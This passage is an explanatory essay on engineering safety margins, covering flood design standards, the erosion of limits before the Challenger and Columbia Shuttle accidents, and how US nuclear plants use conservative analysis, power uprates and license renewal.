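Simple data errors can matter as much as the climate. During Hurricane Floyd in 1999, an observer in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, recorded 11.10 inches of rain in a day, but the archive listed 1.10. NOAA staff found the error while checking records for a new volume of Atlas 14. Losing a station's wettest day can noticeably lower the estimate for rare storms there, whichever statistical model engineers use.

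NOAA plans to organise the projections in the second volume of Atlas 15 by global warming level, from 1.5°C to 5°C in half-degree steps, rather than by date. This separates how rainfall responds to warming from how fast the world will warm. Anyone designing a culvert to last until 2080 will still have to decide how much warming to assume by then.

The US national load standard for buildings, ASCE 7, has dealt with floods mainly by requiring protection against rarer ones. A 2023 supplement replaced the 100-year flood with the 500-year flood as the design flood for most buildings, which cuts the chance of at least one larger flood in 50 years from 39.5% to 9.5%. The stricter requirement also leaves room for flood risk to grow. If the yearly chance of exceeding the design flood gradually tripled over those 50 years, from 0.2% to 0.6%, the 50-year risk would be about 18%, still less than half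 of what the old rule allowed in an unchanging climate.

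## How margins were eroded before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

A margin can also disappear while the hardware and its loads stay the same, if the people in charge keep accepting more damage. This happened before both fatal Space Shuttle accidents. The Shuttle's crew flew in a winged orbiter attached to a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. The orbiter Challenger broke up during launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003. All seven people aboard each orbiter died.

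### A joint that opened instead of closing

The contractor Thiokol built the boosters' steel cases in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. The design therefore allowed no erosion.

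In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times its firing pressure. The steel was strong enough, but the metal around the O-rings bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had predicted that the gap would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Ray's branch chief signed two memos with similar objections, and investigators found no reply to either. Thiokol disputed the measurements, and the two sides had not settled the matter when Challenger was lost.

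In 1980 NASA officially listed the booster joint as having a backup seal, but noted in the same entry that nobody could verify the second O-ring would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. Marshall removed the backup status in December 1982, and NASA headquarters then waived the rule that required a backup. Several managers still believed the second O-ring would work in all but the worst cases.

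### How the limit on erosion rose

After each flight, ships recovered the boosters and engineers examined the seals. These were the main warnings, including some from the separate joint at the nozzle:

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion in a joint between segments | Not discussed at the next flight's readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a segment joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted, because a ring with a 0.095-inch cut had sealed in a test |
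| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the first ring in two segment joints, at 53°F (12°C) | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | First ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; second ring eroded by 0.032 inches | A formal constraint on launches, which Marshall's booster manager waived for six flights in a row |

A safety check probably caused some of this damage. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air. Over successive flights they raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 psi, because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leaking ring. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had a problem in a segment joint, but more than half the flights did after the change to 200 psi. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect and accepted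 it to be sure each ring sealed, which was reasonable only if they also understood how much erosion a ring could survive.

### The "safety factor" of three

Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, told the Rogers Commission that there was a wide margin. A ring had sealed in a test with a cut 0.125 inches deep, and the worst erosion in a segment joint was 0.053 inches, which Mulloy called a factor of two and a half. A questioner pointed out that earlier reviews had relied on a much smaller margin. The ratio depends heavily on which numbers go into it:

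| Deepest cut that sealed in a test | Erosion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches, the worst in a segment joint | 2.4 |
| 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the predicted maximum in 1984 | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.171 inches, in the nozzle joint on 51-B | 0.73 |

The prediction of 0.090 inches assumed that the first ring had sealed, so it left out the most dangerous case, the failure to seal that occurred on 51-B.

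Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three", because erosion on 51-C had reached a third of the ring's radius and a test ring had failed only when cut to a full radius. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, rejected this use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, because a safety factor only makes sense for a part that works as designed. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he explained, the design has failed and there was no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so the erosion was evidence that nobody fully understood the joint.

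An O-ring eroded during a single firing, so inspectors could not catch the damage as it grew, as they can with a slow crack in an airliner. Thiokol's erosion model relied partly on a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve. If the model's predicted maximum of 0.090 inches were too low by the same factor, the erosion could reach 0.180 inches, well beyond the deepest cut with which an O-ring had still sealed.

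Feynman found that NASA had relaxed its standards for the Shuttle's main engines too. The original rule was to certify a part for half the time that two samples had run without failing. After some turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds rather than half that, about 690 seconds. Later tests produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA also stopped counting cracked blades as failures and counted only broken ones. Feynman conceded that inspecting the blades between flights might make this safe, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast the cracks grew.

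Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman thought this reply confused a goal with a fact.

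The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were too few to establish how risky the Shuttle was. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of failure, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 0.96^24, or 38%. After the Columbia accident, the Shuttle had lost two orbiters in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate.

### The launch-eve teleconference

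On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. Thiokol's engineers were worried because cold rubber springs back slowly. In bench tests that simulated the joint opening, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that the second O-ring could be relied on to seal only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

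That evening, Thiokol told NASA by telephone that it would not recommend launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature of any earlier flight. Somebody objected that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. The managers were comparing only the flights with damage, which showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage in segment joints |
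|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be (7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 0.3%, so the pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody could tell from it what would happen at 31°F, the joint temperature listed for Challenger's launch, because that was 22 degrees colder than any previous flight.

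George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. He had some evidence, since an O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, but those tests used a laboratory rig, not a real joint.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

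Lund later told the Rogers Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that its boosters were ready. When the evidence is inconclusive, as it was that night, a launch goes ahead if engineers must prove it dangerous, but not if they must prove it safe. Feynman remarked at the hearing that the engineers could not have proved the danger even though they were right, because five of the seals held on launch day and only one failed.

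Mulloy considered the matter settled at the booster project's level and did not mention the argument to the two senior officials responsible for the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### How foam loss became a maintenance problem

Foam kept ice from forming on the Shuttle's external tank, which held extremely cold liquid fuel and oxygen. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) quotes the original requirement that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the crew. Designers required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from 80 cm.

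Debris struck the orbiter on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that attached the orbiter to the tank. In 1983 NASA recorded the first known loss from this ramp as an in-flight anomaly, a problem that engineers had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the case once technicians had repaired the orbiter, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the foam.

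In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie underneath and may have prevented the heat of re-entry from burning through. Yet NASA increasingly treated foam strikes as a "turnaround" issue, meaning damage to be repaired between flights. In 1992 one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said foam loss was not a safety issue. Managers came to use the two labels almost interchangeably, even though an accepted risk is still a danger.

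NASA tried to stop the foam from shedding. Engineers drilled vent holes in it and made it thinner in places. After an unusually bad flight in 1997, they tested changes over nine missions, then closed the issue when foam loss returned to its usual level. By then managers were comparing foam loss with earlier flights and no longer with the requirement.

On 7 October 2002, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers rejected a recommendation to record it as an in-flight anomaly. They instead asked for a study of the cause and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. One argument for continuing was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

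NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam on a given flight. The estimate left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had no observed foam losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, a rate of about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%, compared with 2% using the safety office's estimate.

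### Schedule margin and Columbia's last flight

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. It needed to show the White House and Congress that the over-budget station could keep to a plan. By late 2002, meeting the date required ten flights in under 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. NASA's administrator received monthly briefings on the remaining days of schedule margin, which had run out by December 2002, but nobody tracked the margin against foam damage in a comparable way.

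Foam from the left bipod ramp hit Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after lift-off on 16 January 2003. To estimate the damage, engineers used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates a tile. Tests had checked it with projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but the team estimated this piece at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times larger. For debris of the same density and speed, the formula makes the depth proportional to:

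diameter × (length / diameter)^0.45

The largest cylinder in the tests was 3/8 inch wide and 3 inches long. The engineers modelled Columbia's foam as a cylinder 6 inches wide and 20 inches long, which by this formula would penetrate about 11 times as deep.

The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this partly because the formula had overestimated damage in the small tests and partly because it did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. The second reason was sound, but a formula that overestimates damage from small debris may not do so for debris 400 times larger. For the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, the engineers relied on a method based on small ice projectiles. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam striking a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice,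 they judged that the panel would survive. Spaceflight Now reproduces the Board's finding that the foam had breached the front edge of the wing.

Pictures of the wing in orbit could have reduced the uncertainty. NASA staff asked for them three times, but managers declined. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, doubted that anything could be done about damage during the flight. She wanted to know whether the earlier reasons for flying with foam loss were sound, because the next launch depended on them. After reading them, she called them "lousy".

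### Competing explanations

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules and came to see each new problem as normal in light of the last. The evidence for this is strong for both accidents. Mulloy agreed at the hearings that the criteria for flying had risen as the erosion got worse, and NASA's reviews formally approved flying with foam loss. But not everyone came to see the damage as normal. Ray had objected since 1977, and by late 1985 the Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling was telling colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors.

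William Starbuck and Frances Milliken's *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988) argues that repeated success makes people confident enough to trim margins, often to save money, until something fails. This fits the engine blades, where NASA deliberately raised the permitted running time. It fits the foam less well, because engineers spent years trying to stop it from falling off.

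Other accounts put more weight on management pressure. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Rogers Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's management was under great pressure to launch, though Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking. The Columbia Board concluded only that the Node 2 date "may have begun to influence" decisions. Pressure helps to explain why Thiokol changed its mind within half an hour. It explains less well why NASA accepted foam damage, because NASA began doing so long before anyone had set a date for Node 2.

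Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, blamed the way Thiokol's engineers presented their data. A chart of all 24 flights would have strengthened their case, and neither NASA nor Thiokol had made one. But the engineers said clearly that cold was the danger, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data on cold O-rings. A better chart might have changed the managers' minds, but only if they had been willing to stop a launch without proof that it would fail.

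These explanations are mostly compatible. Normalisation best explains the years of flying with known damage, while pressure and the missing chart matter more for the night before Challenger's launch.

### Independent technical authority

The Rogers Commission recommended redesigning the joint and creating a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The redesigned joint never caused another accident, but the organisational change was less successful. Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, found that the Shuttle's safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

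The Board considered NASA's management practices as much a cause of the accident as the foam. Its main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund it directly, so it would have no stake in the Shuttle's costs or launch dates. Before Challenger, by contrast, Mulloy had both imposed the launch constraint and waived it, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready on time.

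One Board member, Duane Deal, doubted that NASA would make all the necessary changes before flying again, according to Warwick in FlightGlobal. NASA gave the new authority to its chief engineer and later delegated much of it to engineering managers at its centres. When flights resumed in July 2005, the tank again shed a large piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. This time NASA stopped flying for almost a year.

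In June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both opposed the next launch because of the remaining foam hazard. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. Unlike in 1986, the objection reached the person making the decision, but the independent authority could not stop the launch.

After Columbia, the Shuttle flew 22 missions without a loss before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

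## Conservative analysis, license renewal and power uprates in nuclear plants

NASA let its limits on O-ring and foam damage slip from one flight to the next. American nuclear plants have also used up some of their original margin, but mostly on purpose, under published rules and the supervision of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This has let many reactors run at higher power and for longer than their first licences allowed.

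Reactor fuel consists of uranium pellets inside thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, with water flowing between them. Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material it leaves behind keeps releasing heat. Two minutes after a large reactor shuts down, this decay heat is still about 3% of full power. If the water drains away, decay heat alone can destroy the fuel.

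### From normal operation to failure

Several limits separate normal operation from failure. These are typical pressures for a common American type, the pressurised-water reactor:

| Level | Pressure (psi) |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,235 |
| Reactor shuts down automatically | 2,385 |
| Safety valves open | 2,485 |
| Safety limit | 2,735 |
| Test pressure before the plant first runs | about 3,110 |

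Engineers expect a sound vessel to burst only well above the test pressure. The first pressure margin, 150 psi, lets the plant absorb small disturbances without shutting down. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a plant that exceeds a safety limit must shut down and may not restart until the NRC agrees.

Plant owners must show by calculation that none of the accidents they are required to consider would take the plant past its safety limits. If the pressure limit is 2,735 psi and the worst calculated pressure is 2,650 psi, the owner can use the remaining 85 psi, for example by raising the reactor's power. The margin above the safety limit covers uncertainty about the strength of the vessel and pipes, and the owner cannot use it without the NRC's approval.

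### Assuming the worst

One of the most important calculations concerns a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR) sets conditions that the emergency cooling must meet. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The regulation also limits hydrogen generation and requires the core to keep a shape that water can cool for as long as necessary.

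Cladding melts more than 1,000°F above the temperature limit, but it becomes dangerous before it melts. Hot zirconium, the main metal in cladding, reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle. When cold emergency water hits the brittle cladding, it may shatter into a pile of debris that water cannot easily reach.

An owner can do the calculation as a bounding analysis, with deliberately unfavourable assumptions meant to cover every real case. The required assumptions are in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, and they include the following:

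| Quantity | Required assumption |
|---|---|
| Power before the accident | Normally at least 1.02 times the licensed power |
| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a draft standard from 1971, as if the reactor had run for ever |
| Size of the break | A range, up to a sudden complete break of the largest pipe |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has already happened |
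| Reaction between cladding and steam | A 1962 formula, with no shortage of steam |
| Emergency water that arrives while steam is still rushing out of a pressurised-water reactor | Lost |

Suppose a reactor actually produces 100 megawatts (MW) of decay heat two minutes after shutting down, matching the 1971 standard. The analyst has to assume 100 × 1.02 × 1.2 = 122.4 MW.

Each pessimistic assumption added to an analysis makes the combined case less likely. If five unrelated conditions each have a 1 in 20 chance of being as bad as the analyst assumes, the chance of all five together is about 1 in 3 million. The result is cautious, but nobody can tell from it by how much. Unlike the partial factors in building codes, Appendix K's assumptions are not calibrated to a target reliability.

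A bounding analysis also covers only the accidents it describes, so assuming 20% more decay heat does not protect against operators turning down the cooling. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let water escape from the reactor. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators wrongly believed the reactor had too much water and cut the flow. About half the core melted.

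### Best estimates and the 59-run rule

Since October 1988, owners have also been allowed to use a realistic model of emergency cooling, provided they estimate the uncertainty in the analysis and show a high probability of staying within the limits. The NRC's staff accept a probability of 95% as high enough. The NRC (1988) explained that research since the 1974 rules had greatly improved knowledge of how emergency cooling performs.

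To estimate the uncertainty, engineers give each uncertain input, such as decay heat or the rate at which water leaves the break, a range and a probability distribution. They draw a random value for each input, simulate the accident, record the highest cladding temperature and repeat. Each run is slow, so engineers need to know how many are enough.

Let T be the temperature that 95% of all possible cases stay below. Any single random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below T, and n independent runs all stay below it with a probability of 0.95^n. The chance that the hottest run reaches at least T is therefore:

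confidence = 1 − 0.95^n

For 58 runs, this is 94.9%. For 59 runs, it is 95.2%. An engineer who does 59 runs and reports the hottest can be 95% confident that the figure covers at least 95% of cases. The number of uncertain inputs makes no difference, and neither does the shape of their distributions. Stricter requirements need more runs:

| Share of cases covered | Confidence | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
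| 90% | 95% | 29 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 95% | 99% | 90 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

The same reasoning works for several limits at once. If all 59 runs satisfy the limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, the engineer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of cases would satisfy all three.

The method fails if engineers choose among batches. If exactly 5% of cases exceed the limit, one batch of 59 runs has a 4.8% chance of missing them all, but an owner who tries up to three batches and submits the first clean one has a 14% chance of getting a misleading result. A more serious weakness is that the 95% confidence covers only random sampling error. All the runs use the same model, so if the model leaves out something important, every run shares the error, and even 10,000 runs would not reveal it.

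To guard against model drift, the rules require owners to report, at least once a year, any change or error that affects the calculated temperature. If the changes add up to more than 50°F, owners must report them within 30 days. They must add the sizes of the changes and ignore the signs, so corrections of +30°F and −30°F count as 60°F. Two errors that cancel leave the prediction unchanged but are still a reason to doubt the model.

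### Three kinds of power uprate

A power uprate is a permanent increase in the power at which a reactor may run. NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* divides them into three categories:

| Kind | Usual increase | What makes it possible | What the owner mainly has to re-analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | A more accurate measurement of reactor power | The accuracy of the new instrument, and whether existing accident analyses still cover the plant |
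| Stretch | Up to about 7% | Capacity already in the design | Accidents at the new power, and instrument settings |
| Extended | Up to about 20% | Major new equipment, such as turbines, pumps and transformers | Nearly the whole plant, including accidents, containment, electrical systems, vibration and operators' response times |

The smallest kind of power uprate uses the 2% that Appendix K adds to the licensed power to allow for measurement error. Operators calculate a reactor's power largely from the flow of water that carries its heat away, and in 2000 the NRC let owners with better flowmeters assume a smaller error. In *Final Rule*, Travers (2000), the NRC's top staff official, told the commissioners that the change would allow "small but cost-beneficial power uprates".

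If a new flowmeter reduces the possible error in measured power to 0.4%, the owner can raise the licensed power by 1.02 / 1.004 − 1, or 1.6%. The accident analysis still assumes 102% of the old power, so its result does not change, but the reactor runs closer to the assumed power. For a plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity, the gain is about 16 MW.

When an uprate relies on more accurate measurement, the remaining margin depends on the instrument's accuracy. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in January 2004 the NRC approved a 1.6% uprate for the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, from 1,500 to 1,524 MW of heat. The supplier then warned that the ultrasonic flowmeter might be too inaccurate to support the uprate. The owner, which had not yet used the increase, asked the NRC to restore the 1,500 MW limit, and the NRC agreed within a week.

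Larger uprates affect decay heat as well as fuel temperature. A reactor running at 20% more power produces 20% more decay heat, so if operators had 60 minutes before water boiled down to a dangerous level before the uprate, they have 50 after it. The NRC's training material describes the analyses for these uprates as complex and spanning many technical disciplines.

An early tally by Nuclear Engineering International counted 105 uprates approved since 1977, which together added about as much capacity as four large new plants. The first extended uprate, at Monticello in Minnesota, raised power by only 6.3%, so uprate categories depend on more than the size of the increase.

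### The Quad Cities steam dryers

The Quad Cities plant in Illinois has two boiling-water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine directly. A steam dryer, a large assembly of metal plates at the top of the vessel, removes droplets from the steam. The dryer has no safety function, but loose pieces could jam the valves that seal off the reactor in an accident.

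In 2001 the NRC approved a 17.8% power uprate for both reactors. Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. About three months later, operators noticed that the steam was wetter than it should have been. They shut the reactor down in July and found that a cover plate had broken off the steam dryer and fragments had travelled down a steam line. The owner, Exelon, fitted a stronger plate. In 2003 another part of the same dryer cracked, and a piece broke off the dryer in Unit 1.

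The main cause turned out to be sound waves in the steam. Steam flowing past the mouth of a short, closed side pipe sheds eddies, as air does when someone blows across a bottle. If the eddies form at the pipe's natural frequency, the sound waves become much stronger and can travel back up the steam line to the dryer.

Suppose a side pipe 0.15 m wide rings at 150 cycles per second, and the eddies follow a common approximation:

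eddies per second = 0.4 × steam speed / pipe width

At 50 m/s, the pipe's mouth sheds 133 eddies per second, too few to make the pipe resonate. A 17.8% uprate raises the steam speed to about 59 m/s and the rate to 157, and the steam passes through 56 m/s, where resonance is strongest, on the way. Resonance can multiply the forces many times, far more than the 39% increase an engineer would have predicted by scaling them with the square of the speed. At 150 cycles per second, a plate goes through a billion stress cycles in 77 days, so even a modest stress can crack it within months.

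The usual calculations left out this failure mode, as they had left out flutter at the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Even hundreds of degrees of margin on cladding temperature would not have protected the dryer. Repairing the dryer did not remove the acoustic loads from the steam pipes, which helps to explain why it cracked again. Exelon installed new dryers in 2005, with sensors on the one in Unit 2, and later added branches to the steam pipes to change how they resonated. For later extended uprates of boiling-water reactors, the NRC expected owners to analyse the dryer for acoustic loads and raise power in steps while monitoring vibration.

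### From 40 years to 80

Congress limited the first reactor licences to 40 years. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC attributes this limit to "antitrust and financial reasons", not safety. But engineers then used 40 years in many of their calculations, so parts of each plant had an approved life of 40 years.

Owners of US reactors can renew an operating license for 20 years at a time. In 2000, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland became the first plant allowed to run for 60 years. Turkey Point in Florida became the first allowed to run for 80 years in 2019. Most US reactors have now run for more than 40 years.

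The review focuses on long-lived parts that do not move, such as pipes, cables, concrete and the reactor vessel. Operators test pumps and valves regularly and usually notice when one fails, but a cable can lose its insulation slowly without any sign until an accident exposes it to steam. For each kind of ageing, the owner needs a management programme that specifies what inspectors will look for, how often, and what finding will lead to a repair.

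For every analysis that assumed a fixed life, owners must also either show that the old result still holds, extend the calculation to the new date, or manage the ageing through inspection and replacement. Metal fatigue is a typical example. Suppose designers allowed for 200 heat-ups and cool-downs of a pipe nozzle in 40 years and calculated that these would use 60% of its fatigue life. After 30 years the plant has been through only 70, a rate that would give 187 in 80 years, so the old analysis seems to cover twice the original period.

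Later experiments, however, showed that metal fatigues faster in hot reactor water than in laboratory air. If the water halves the nozzle's life, 187 cycles use 112% of it (187/200 × 60% × 2), and the owner has to refine the analysis, inspect the nozzle or replace it. The plant did have spare cycles, but the correction for water eliminates that margin before the plant can use it. License renewal gives owners a reason to look for new findings like this, much as the limit of validity does for aircraft makers.

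### How a reactor vessel becomes brittle

The reactor vessel is a steel container with walls several inches thick, and no American owner has ever replaced one. Neutrons escaping from the core gradually damage the vessel's steel. Steel is tough when warm and brittle when cold, and neutron damage raises the temperature below which it becomes brittle.

In some accidents at pressurised-water reactors, cold emergency water pours into a hot vessel that is still under pressure. The hotter metal behind the inner surface keeps it from shrinking as it cools, which puts the surface in tension. If the steel has become brittle, a small existing crack could then run through the wall. Assuming weak emergency cooling is conservative for the fuel but can be optimistic for the vessel, where the worst case is a strong, cold flow. Analysts therefore need a separate worst case for each.

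The Code of Federal Regulations sets screening limits on a reference temperature for the steel. The limit is 270°F for plates, forgings and welds that run along the vessel, and 300°F for welds that run around it. The owner calculates:

reference temperature = starting value + shift + margin

shift = chemistry factor × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

margin = 2√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. The chemistry factor is higher for steel with more copper and nickel. σ₁ is the uncertainty in the starting value, and σ₂ is the uncertainty in the shift, normally 28°F for a weld. The margin is therefore two standard deviations, which is more transparent than most of the allowances in Appendix K.

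Take a weld along the vessel with a well-measured starting value of 10°F, so that σ₁ is practically zero, and a chemistry factor of 160°F:

| Years of operation | Dose f | Shift | Reference temperature, standard margin of 56°F | Reference temperature, margin of 28°F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.50 | 178°F | 244°F | 216°F |
| 60 | 2.25 | 195°F | 261°F | 233°F |
| 80 | 3.00 | 207°F | 273°F | 245°F |

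With the standard margin, the weld passes at 60 years and fails at 80. Damage builds up more slowly as the dose grows, so doubling the operating life raises the shift by only 16%. An uprate also adds to the dose. If it increased neutron production by 15% in the reactor's second 40 years, the final figure would be about 3°F higher.

The last column shows the benefit of measurement. When a plant is built, engineers place capsules containing samples of the vessel's steel inside the vessel, usually closer to the core than the wall is. They periodically remove a capsule and break the samples to measure how brittle the steel has become. If the results are consistent enough, the rule halves σ₂. In this example the samples confirm the predicted shift, and the weld now passes at 80 years with 25°F to spare.

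Samples close to the core also age faster than the vessel. If they receive neutrons at twice the rate the wall does, a capsule of samples removed in year 30 indicates the wall's condition in year 60. Few other ageing parts give such early warning. The method is imperfect because a dose received quickly may not do exactly the same damage as one received slowly, and because plants loaded their capsules with a 40-year life in mind.

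A vessel that exceeds its screening limit may still be safe. Owners must reduce the neutron dose where practicable, usually by putting used fuel at the edge of the core, and may submit a more detailed analysis. After new research found that the risk of fracture was lower than regulators had thought, the NRC added an alternative rule in 2010 with higher temperature limits for owners who inspect their vessels more thoroughly.

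### Changes a plant can make alone

Plants make many small changes every year, and the NRC cannot approve each one in advance. A rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 sorts them. An owner needs approval for a change that would do any of the following:

- raise the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
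- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the cladding
- depart from the methods of calculation described in the plant's safety report

Until 1999, plant owners applying the rule also had to determine whether a change reduced the margin of safety behind a plant's operating limits. The current version protects the limit itself. A change that raises the calculated cladding temperature from 2,000°F to 2,100°F does not exceed the limit, though the owner may still have to report it.

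Increases that each count as "minimal" can add up. For radiation doses, industry guidance that the NRC endorses generally treats an increase as minimal if it uses no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 10 and the limit is 25, the first change can add 1.5 and the second can add 1.35, which is 10% of the remaining gap. Seven such changes can use up more than half of the original gap without the operator asking the NRC for permission, although for some accidents a lower ceiling applies first.

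The test also depends on whether the owner foresees what could go wrong. Southern California Edison relied largely on 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant, the last of them in 2011. In January 2012, one of the new generators' thousands of thin tubes, which carry radioactive water, leaked. The tubes had been vibrating in a direction the designers had not expected and had worn against each other. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The new generators had made a different kind of malfunction possible, but the owner could have recognized this when applying the test only if it had already known about the vibration.

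### Was the recaptured conservatism real margin?

The industry's case is strongest for the heat calculations, because later measurements reduced the uncertainty in decay heat to a few per cent. The extra 20% in Appendix K is much more than is needed to cover that uncertainty. The NRC also says that designers gave US reactors excess capacity so that owners could raise their power later. *Facilitating Power Uprates at Nuclear Power Plants*, from the industry's research institute, EPRI, helps owners find the highest technically achievable uprate.

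The purpose of the 2% allowance on power is less clear. The original rule, quoted in NRC (1999), required it "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests that instrument error was only one example. The NRC could find no explicit basis for the figure in the records from 1974, so it asked the public whether the 2% had covered anything else. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, the reply from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, includes the question. The rule now says only "to allow for instrumentation error". Better flowmeters justified giving up the part of the 2% that covered flowmeters, but we cannot establish whether there was another part because the record does not explain the figure.

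Excess conservatism has compensated for mistakes. The Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a heat transfer formula mentioned in Appendix K, predicts too much cooling under some conditions. The NRC let existing models keep using it until some other change or correction lowered their calculated temperature by 50°F or more. The NRC was relying on pessimism elsewhere in the calculation to offset a known error, so an owner who removed that pessimism as waste would also have removed the protection.

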